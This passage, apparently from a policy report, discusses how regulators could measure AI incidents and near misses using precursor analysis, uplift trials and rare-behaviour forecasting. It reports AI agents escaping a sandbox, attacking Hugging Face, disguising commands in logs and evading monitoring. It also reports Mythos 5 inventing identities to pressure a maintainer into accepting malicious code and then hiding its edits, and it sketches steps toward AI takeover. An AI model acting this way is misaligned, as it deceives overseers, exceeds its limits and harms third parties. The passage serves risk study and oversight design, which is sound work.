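Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME* that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% in a year. AI may have become more dangerous, but people were also using it more, and journalists may have been paying closer attention.

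Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check such a count because California requires companies testing them to report every collision and the miles they drive. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the state's monthly collision totals with the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The correlation was 0.12, so each series explains only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. The database never recorded more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 reports.

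Abraham and colleagues also found that the number of incidents stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024. The number per mile seemed to fall, though the trend was not statistically significant. They could calculate that rate only because California had published the number of miles driven. Nobody records how often people make deepfakes, so the researchers had to estimate it from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

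Harmless failures rarely appear in these catalogues. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 public records of events involving AI agents. In 92 of them the agent failed without an attacker causing it, and 87 of those failures did real harm. Only about 1 in 18 of these recorded failures was harmless, whereas Heinrich thought 10 in 11 accidents injured nobody. The registry's share is probably so low because companies and users seldom publicise a failure that hurt no one. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to estimate failure rates, and note that NASA gives a similar warning about ASRS.

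METR, the outside evaluator, has assembled a set of cases closer to a near-miss record. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on information and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR published it with a list of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and used some deception. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the logs.

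METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 that companies shared anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's safety reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. A regulator who ranked developers by this count would penalise Anthropic for publishing more. METR chose its own 18 cases from more than 100 instances of cheating because they looked the most interesting, so they don't show how often incidents occur. METR also could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or kept to themselves.

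Even detailed incident reports leave out much of what a regulator would need. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 22 reports of agents exceeding their limits, published between January 2025 and September 2026. Nine left unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within those limits. Five omitted whether the agent stopped or carried on. Most reports of incidents during evaluations gave no detection date.

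Most importantly, the reports omit how many times agents tried something forbidden before they succeeded, and how often a barrier stopped them. An escape on the first attempt suggests a weak barrier, while an escape on the thousandth suggests a strong barrier and a very persistent agent. These cases need different remedies, but they would look much the same in a report that describes only the successful attempt.

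Regulators also have to decide what to count as one event. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents and 17,600 automated actions, and a database could record it as one incident or as hundreds.

### Turning reports into rates

Suppose AI agents exceed their limits 1,000 times in one year and 600 times in the next. Developers report 10% of these events in the first year and 30% in the second, because the regulator has made reporting easier. Meanwhile, the number of agent runs doubles.

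| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True events | 1,000 | 600 | −40% |
| Share reported | 10% | 30% | ×3 |
| Reports received | 100 | 180 | +80% |
| Agent runs | 1 million | 2 million | ×2 |
| Reports per million runs | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| True events per million runs | 1,000 | 300 | −70% |

The regulator sees 80% more reports even though each run has become 70% less likely to go wrong. Dividing the reports by the number of runs helps, but it still shows a fall of only 10%. The relationship is

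reports = runs × events per run × share reported

so the regulator needs to know both the number of runs and the share of events that developers report. The same arithmetic can make a worsening record look better. If true events doubled to 2,000 while the share reported fell from 10% to 4%, the regulator would receive 80 reports instead of 100.

Aviation has had similar swings. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. By 2023 the total was back to 106,087, and NASA called the surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. Rosenkrans (2012) found that air traffic controllers also began sending far more reports after they got their own voluntary programme. The new programme is a more plausible explanation for that increase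 than a sudden decline in their performance.

The share of incidents that people report varies widely. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Federal inspectors found in 2012 that staff at American hospitals had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Earlier hospital studies had counted reports without measuring how many events occurred, as ENTtoday (2012) noted. The inspectors could calculate the share because doctors had reviewed a sample of patients' medical records and found harm that nobody had reported.

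NASA once tried to measure aviation incidents by surveying pilots instead of waiting for reports. Outside reviewers concluded that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*).

AI developers should find this easier than airlines or hospitals, because they can keep complete logs of what their agents did. An auditor could read a random sample of runs, whether or not anyone had reported a problem. At the rates in the table, a sample of 11,000 runs each year would contain about 11 events in the first year and 3 in the second, a drop just large enough to reach two standard errors. But the sample would have to come from all of the developer's runs, and a developer can easily miss some of them, as Anthropic did when its search for break-ins overlooked a set of transcripts.

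### Punishing near misses without losing the reports

Effects-based accountability gives a regulator a reason to penalise near misses, but penalties can discourage people from reporting them. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems designed both to teach safety lessons and to hold companies accountable are rare in practice. They suggest that the two purposes may need separate systems, because a voluntary scheme will not work if people expect a report to lead to a fine.

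Suppose a company pays $1 million for each near miss it reports and $5 million for each one the regulator catches it hiding. If the regulator discovers 10% of hidden events, hiding one costs $500,000 on average, so a company that cares only about money will stay quiet. The penalty for hiding would have to exceed $10 million to make reporting less expensive. At the same rate of discovery, California's maximum fine of $1 million would cost a company only $100,000 on average for each hidden event. A company might easily expect to lose more than that from the bad publicity or delayed release that an honest report could cause.

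The usual way to encourage reporting is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from specified penalties if they meet certain conditions. If reporting a near miss did developers no harm, even a small penalty for hiding one would be enough to make them report it. GovAI's proposed pilot schemes and the White House task force's advice to limit liability are both based on this idea. An AI version of the ASRS rule might waive fines for a developer that reports a near miss within ten days, provided it did not cause the near miss deliberately and injured nobody.

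Copying the rest of the aviation system would be harder. Removing names protects a pilot because there are so many pilots, but only a few companies develop frontier models. Anyone in the industry could probably guess which company had lost control of a particular kind of agent. Confidentiality would work better for individual employees. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

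Pilots also have a stronger personal reason to want hazards fixed because they are on the plane. An AI company might bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it could use a safe harbour as an easy way to protect itself without fixing the weakness. The Washington collision shows that even a regulator with plenty of data may not act on it.

One solution is to waive the fine for the first agent that escapes through a weakness, provided the developer reports the escape promptly. The developer would lose this protection if another agent escaped in the same way after the repair deadline. The penalty would still depend on an outcome, and developers would have little reason to hide the first escape.

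They might still hide the second, or argue that it had a different cause, so someone independent would have to investigate both. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious ones. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

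## Estimating how close a near miss came to catastrophe

A simple count of near misses gives the same weight to an event one failure away from disaster and an event five failures away. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme distinguishes between them by estimating, for each serious event at a nuclear plant, the chance that the event would have ended in damage to the reactor's core. A similar estimate for AI incidents would let a regulator measure harm that almost happened.

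### How the nuclear programme works

In 1978 a review committee urged the NRC to make more use of operating data when assessing risk. The agency set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) describes the steps. Plants must report certain failures. A government laboratory in Idaho fully reviews 300 to 400 of these reports a year, and screening removes about 85% of all reports. An analyst then examines each remaining event, if necessary with a computer model of the plant where it happened.

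The model uses event trees. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and splits in two at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier works. Every path ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core. The analyst assigns a failure probability of 1 to whatever failed in the real event and leaves everything else at its usual failure probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding up the probabilities of the paths that end in core damage gives the estimated probability of core damage.

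Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. In a simplified event tree, three barriers to core damage remain. The other generator has a 5% chance of failing, a steam-driven pump has a 10% chance, and the crew has a 20% chance of failing to restore power in time. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 1,000. The NRC calls this the conditional core damage probability.

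When equipment is broken but nothing happens that would require it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The NRC sorts both kinds of result by the same thresholds, listed in its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.

| Estimated chance of core damage | NRC's term |
| --- | --- |
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 (higher for some reactor shutdowns) | Precursor |
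| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

The best-known significant precursor of recent decades occurred at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In early 2002, workers found that acid leaking through cracked nozzles had eaten a cavity in the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The lining held, but if it had burst, cooling water would have poured out. The emergency pumps would then have had to recycle the spilled water through a screen that debris could have clogged, and the high-pressure pumps might also have failed. The NRC estimated that these faults together created a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage.

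The highest value the NRC lists is 0.4, for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, this figure (39% before rounding) was the chance of core damage if another fire disabled the same equipment. The crew avoided core damage in 1975 partly by improvising repairs with spare parts that nobody had required the warehouse to stock.

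These estimates don't depend on fault. They include equipment that was out of service for routine maintenance as well as equipment that the operator had neglected. The precursor programme therefore measures something close to an effect, while a separate NRC process rates the operator's failings.

The NRC also uses the results to judge its own performance. Its goal was at most one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999), and a later NRC report gives a target of zero. In another report, the NRC counted 138 precursors in a decade and named Davis-Besse in 2002 as the last significant one.

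### From single events to an accident rate

Adding up the probabilities gives the number of core-damage accidents that the events would have caused on average. Dividing by the number of years that reactors were in service gives a rate:

accidents per reactor-year ≈ (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / reactor-years

The NRC included an industry-wide estimate in its precursor report for 1980 and 1981. The table applies the formula to the NRC's list of significant precursors, using rounded figures for reactor-years. The list leaves out Three Mile Island because that accident damaged the core.

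| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of probabilities | Reactor-years | Estimated rate per reactor-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1973–1979 | 33 | 0.96 | about 400 | 1 in 400 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 | 0.044 | about 900 | 1 in 20,000 |

The total for the 1970s is close to the one core-damage accident at American power reactors that decade. This match is encouraging, but one accident would also be consistent with a true average of 0.1 or 4. The fall in the 1980s may reflect changes in the models and screening rules as well as safer plants.

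The Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California account for 0.7 of the 0.96. If the analysts overestimated those two, the estimated rate for the whole industry is much too high. An estimate for one company would be even less stable, and the National Academy of Engineering notes that the programme's main purpose was to assess all plants together. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so one badly judged incident could determine which of them looked most dangerous.

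### Accidents missing from the models

In September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open and let cooling water escape. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes.

Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Its operators made the same mistake at nearly full power, and about half the core melted. Risk models of the time included small leaks and operators who failed to act, but they barely covered operators who switched off a working safety system.

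The NRC's list gives the 1977 event a probability of 1 in 1,000, the lowest value that qualifies as significant. A regulator working down the list would have reached the closest precedent for Three Mile Island last. The estimate could still be correct, because events with a 1-in-1,000 chance sometimes happen. But the description of the event was more useful than its estimated probability, as with the United crew's escape near Dulles.

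The Fukushima accident exposed a different gap. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The flood disabled nearly all of the plant's 13 emergency generators. Multiplying the generators' separate failure rates would have given a negligible chance of this, because that calculation leaves out events that disable many generators at once.

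American precursor analyses had also concentrated on failures that began inside the plant. They usually left out earthquakes, floods and fires unless one of these had shut down a reactor or the fault affected the plant's protection against them. The NRC did not finish adding earthquakes to all its plant models until December 2017.

### An AI example

Suppose an AI agent has escaped its sandbox and is trying to change the chemical dose at a water treatment plant. The sandbox has failed, so its failure probability is now 1. Three barriers remain:

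- the developer's monitoring, which misses the agent 20% of the time;
- the developer's password store, which fails to keep the plant's password from the agent 5% of the time; and
- the plant's operators, who fail to correct the dose in time 1% of the time.

If the failures are independent, the chance that all three barriers fail is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But the agent may have evaded the monitoring by taking over an administrator's account, and that account might also have given it access to the password store.

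| Assumption | Monitoring fails | Password store fails | Operators fail | Chance of all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures are independent | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Losing the monitoring weakens the password store | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Whatever defeats the monitoring defeats everything | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 5 |

In the middle row, the near miss moves from an important precursor to a significant one on the NRC's scale. An engineer who tested the password store only while the monitoring was working would measure 5% and miss the problem. To find it, the engineer would have to disable the monitoring and test the store again.

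### Asking how the past could have gone worse

An event tree contains only the paths that its builders thought of. Analysts can look for others with downward counterfactual analysis, which examines how a past event could have turned out worse. The term comes from psychology, and Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeller at RMS, brought it into risk analysis in 2016. In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, Woo (2017) observes that actuaries treat past losses as fixed, although chance could easily have produced different ones.

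*Reimagining History* (2017), a report by RMS and the insurance market Lloyd's, recommended the method to insurers. One of its examples is what would have happened if the wind had blown onshore during the Fukushima accident. Weather records show how often the wind there blows onshore, so an analyst can estimate the probability of this counterfactual as well as its cost. In *What if?*, also from Lloyd's, Woo adds that regulators could use such cases to test whether an insurer's catastrophe models are too optimistic.

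Insurance News gives the example of a 2014 fire that spread up Melbourne's Lacrosse apartment building through flammable cladding. Everyone escaped. Asking how a similar fire might have killed people could have drawn attention to flammable cladding before the 2017 fire at London's Grenfell Tower killed 72 people.

People seldom ask how much worse a near miss could have been, because they tend to treat a lucky escape as a success. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* gives the extra work involved as another reason. The method's obvious weakness is that anyone can turn a minor event into a catastrophe by changing enough facts. It is more useful if the analyst changes one fact at a time and gives evidence that each change was a real possibility.

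### The Hugging Face attack as a precursor

A precursor analysis of OpenAI's escaped agents must first specify a catastrophe, such as an incident with more than 50 deaths, as in California's law. The agents had already defeated the barriers meant to keep them apart and off the internet. The monitoring had also failed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterwards. Because they failed, all of these barriers get a failure probability of 1.

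For the attack to kill people, the agents would still have had to turn to a target where a computer intrusion can be fatal, get past its defences, and continue until they had done the damage. The base-rate problem arises here because nobody has observed how often these remaining barriers fail. Nuclear plants test emergency generators every month, so the NRC has a long record of how often they don't start, but there is no comparable record of AI agents attacking water plants or hospitals.

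Suppose experts can agree only on ranges: 5% to 50% for the agents choosing such a target, 1% to 50% for getting in, and 0.1% to 10% for continuing undisturbed. The estimated probability of catastrophe then ranges from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 40. The low end is below the NRC's threshold for a precursor, and the high end is 25 times its threshold for reporting an event to Congress.

The failures are also far from independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how one agent discovered that uploading a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server share unrelated files. Another agent reproduced this and posted it on the agents' message board. Hundreds quickly switched to the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand.

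Suppose a barrier stops any one agent 99.9% of the time. If 700 agents try it independently, there is about a 50% chance that at least one gets through. That success lets in only one agent if the agents can't communicate, but it may let in all 700 if they can. The failure of the barrier that kept the agents from communicating therefore weakened every barrier after it.

Downward counterfactuals don't need failure rates, so they are easier to apply here.

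| What happened | How it could have been worse | What we know about the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agents attacked a company that hosts software | They attacked a hospital | They wanted information about their test, which a hospital would not have had |
| Many agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of the attack's main coordinators | The runs continued | The investigators don't know why the runs ended |
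| Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July | It noticed them later | OpenAI itself took until 20 July to find evidence that its agents were responsible |
| The agents tried to fool an automated scorer | They tried to fool people | They developed a way to disguise commands in logs that people also read |

The early end to the runs is the most troubling entry. It helped limit the attack, but a regulator who doesn't know what caused it can't call it a safeguard or estimate how often it would work. The hospital is a less natural alternative because it would have required the agents to have a different goal. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

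### The limits of the investigation

Most of these details come from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back after they raised questions about the data. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential information from their report.

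OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records were from 7 July onwards. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, but the investigators did not examine this. They also did not examine an incident between 13 and 19 July in which, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

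They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. A precursor analysis depends heavily on both, because they determine the failure rates of the remaining barriers.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board that week. Parts of many transcripts were missing, often because a computer environment had reset. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the log show a different command from the one it ran, which the investigators discovered on their second-to-last day. The examples were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering.

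No human could have read all the material in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model, and the other 95% ran an internal OpenAI model. The investigators had no access to the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The AI analysts made errors that took time to catch, and the investigators could not rule out that the analysts had lied.

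On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the choice of AI analyst "laughably unacceptable" if models really are scheming together. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice provided more information when the first set proved inadequate. The investigation is good evidence that the agents cooperated on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about what they didn't do.

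### "More than 50% of the way"

Two days after the investigators published their report, Cotra (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating AI models were known for six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

A judgement that AI is halfway to takeover is about distance, and it doesn't imply a 50% chance of takeover. Suppose takeover requires ten steps and five have happened, so AI is halfway there. If each remaining step has a 90% chance, the chance of completing them all is 59%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 1 in 32, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 1 in 100,000.

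The percentage also depends on the starting point. Cotra started from single agents that edited tests or looked up answers. Starting from the chatbots of 2022 would give an even higher percentage.

Turning the judgement into a probability would require a definition of takeover, a deadline, and a list of the remaining steps. The expanded version of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* gives a rough list. In it, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into the operation and weaken the company's monitoring. The company hands more and more work to the agents until they control it. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems, which could let the agents seize power.

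Each step would need a probability that assumes the earlier steps had happened, including the chance that people notice and stop the operation. For part of the first step, Cotra forecasts that agents will probably be capable of setting up such an operation within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Estimating how often capable agents would try is a separate task that would take repeated trials. METR says a full investigation would need to reproduce the agents' behaviour in similar situations, The Decoder reported.

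Few critics have addressed Cotra's estimate directly. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, one reader listed routes to takeover, such as engineered diseases, nuclear threats and a sudden coup by robots, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra expected only the first step in that time. A third doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish their task.

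Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects the idea of machines going rogue. Khlaaf now works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf says that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility.

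If Khlaaf is right, the chance of a repeat depends largely on whether OpenAI repairs its testing environment. Accepting this view would lower the estimate for the next incident but make OpenAI more answerable for this one. An event tree can include both views because Khlaaf criticizes the barriers that failed in July, while Cotra mostly warns that the remaining ones may not hold against more capable agents.

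## Estimating unrealised harm from trials and simulations

Instead of waiting for a near miss to analyse, researchers can run experiments in which people or AI models attempt something that resembles a step towards a catastrophe. These experiments produce the repeated, recorded outcomes that disparate-impact law depends on. But none of those outcomes is a catastrophe, so an analyst needs further assumptions to estimate harm from them.

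### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much an AI system helps people with dangerous tasks. Researchers typically let all participants use the internet, give only some of them access to AI, and compare the results. The difference directly measures the model's marginal risk. Nobody can run such a trial on a real weapon, so participants do harmless work that requires similar skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without large language models on five biology tasks. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three tasks that together model a technique for producing viruses. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

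The trial had too few successes to show that the models were useless. By the standard-error formula used for hiring tests, the result is compatible with AI lowering the success rate by nine percentage points or raising it by six, which would almost double it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

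Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Keeping equipment sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy are probably easier to learn from a video than from text.

Trials of work done at a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer tasks that required programming. Participants were about four times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone. Experts had attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

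The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did. The novices were therefore not getting all the help available, and a more skilled user might have gained more.

Anthropic found a smaller but still substantial effect in a trial it ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with the model scored 63%.

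These results suggest that in mid-2025 AI helped novices much more with knowledge and planning than with laboratory work. If laboratory skill is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, a fourfold gain on written questions is a poor measure of the danger. The laboratory result was also out of date by the time the paper appeared, six months after the trial ended, because developers had since released stronger models.

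### From success rates to added risk

To turn an uplift result into an estimate of harm, an analyst also needs to know how often people try to cause a catastrophe:

added catastrophes per year = attempts per year × (chance of success with AI − chance of success without it)

Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%.

| Attempts per year | Added catastrophes per year | Average wait for one added catastrophe |
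| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 10 | 0.02 | 50 years |
| 100 | 0.2 | 5 years |

The number of attempts matters as much as the change in their chance of success, but nobody has a full count of them. The historical record includes a few, such as those of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons before it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it omits any that nobody discovered. A developer can count suspicious requests to its model, but many of these come from students, novelists and researchers, and some attackers will use a different model.

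The formula also holds only if AI leaves the number of attempts unchanged. The laboratory trial found signs that language models made it easier for novices to start a task, so AI might lead more people to try. If attempts rose from 10 a year to 20 while the chance of success rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, the expected number of catastrophes would rise from 0.01 a year to 0.06. AI would then add 0.05 a year, compared with 0.02 if attempts stayed at 10. An uplift trial can't measure a change in the number of attempts because the researchers assign the task to every participant.

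Even the change in success is too small to measure directly. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% at two standard errors, a trial would need about 4,000 people in each group, more than 50 times as many as the laboratory trial had. Researchers therefore test people on an easier task. They have to assume how success at that task relates to success at the real one, which involves more steps and a risk of arrest.

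A trial that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence of safety. The laboratory trial could not rule out a rise of six percentage points, which is 30 times the rise in the example. The two figures concern different tasks, though, so an analyst can't simply substitute one for the other.

### Forecasting rare outputs from common ones

Some dangerous behaviour is too rare to appear in an ordinary test. A developer might try 1,000 requests for dangerous information and see the model refuse them all, but people may send it billions of requests a day once it is in use.

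*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from those 1,000 refusals. The method estimates how often each request would produce a dangerous answer if someone sent it repeatedly, which the paper calls the elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate this by sending a request many times, or calculate the probability of one particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. If the model would answer one request once in 10,000 tries and another once in a million, the first is more worrying, even though a single try of either would almost certainly produce a refusal.

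The method then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

which rises as *p* rises. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of requests that score above *ψ*. For a wide range of distributions, the highest scores fall close to a straight line:

ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten riskiest requests in the test, then extends the resulting line to rarer, riskier requests. If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability toward zero by the same proportion.

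Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the next values are about 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2.

| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces a dangerous answer | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
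| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The forecast depends heavily on the measurements. If the second measurement had been 1 in 30,000, the forecast for a million requests would have been 1 in 72.

A developer also has to consider the many requests that each carry much less risk. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk can be high even when no single request regularly gets past the model's refusals.

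To test the method, they had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these requests and checked them against larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of tests, some starting from only 100 requests, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. Some misses were very large, so the average error was a factor of about 50.

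A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the requests, underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. The difference was greater when Jones and colleagues forecast how often a request would exceed a set level of risk. In forecasts based on 1,000 requests, the extreme-value method was wrong by an average factor of about 6 and the bell curve by a factor of about 11,000. Most requests are harmless, so a curve that fits them well can be very inaccurate for the few high-risk ones.

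They also tried the method on power-seeking and similar behaviour, using 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give a model. These forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the model only answered multiple-choice questions, and it might act differently on a real task.

The method has been tested over a much shorter range than a regulator would need. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. They expect the extrapolation to hold, but checking it would take a billion requests.

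The forecasts also assume that future requests will resemble the test requests. Attackers learn from refusals and change their approach, and other users find new uses for a model, so a forecast based on past requests may be wrong about later ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep updating the forecast while a model is in use. This would help with gradual changes but could miss a sudden one.

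Finally, a dangerous answer leads to harm only if someone acts on it and succeeds. Estimating harm from a forecast of dangerous answers therefore still requires the number of attempts, which is unknown.

### Replaying a real incident

When a model has done something dangerous, researchers can rerun the same situation with one condition changed and see whether the model behaves differently. The best example so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

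In July 2026 AISI was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, in which an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

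In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

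Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions. That is 21%, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

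The incident has several possible causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people online. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The model may also have thought that the situation was simulated and that nobody could be hurt.

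AISI tested this last explanation by rebuilding the scenario as a simulation. In some replays, it told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If the model had attacked only because it thought the people were fictional, this should have lowered the attack rate, but it did not (AISI, 2026).

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

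This is strong evidence that the attack wasn't an innocent misunderstanding that a clearer instruction would have prevented. There are at least two other explanations. The model may not have believed AISI's warning, or it may have believed it and attacked anyway. The replay can't fully separate these, partly because its target really is simulated, so a model that dismisses the warning is right even if it reasons badly about the evidence. AISI can't solve this problem by using a real victim.

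Anthropic saw similar reasoning outside AISI's tests. It reviewed the break-ins by Claude models that it had disclosed over the summer and found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The replays are more relevant to real use because a model can make the same mistake when the victims are real.

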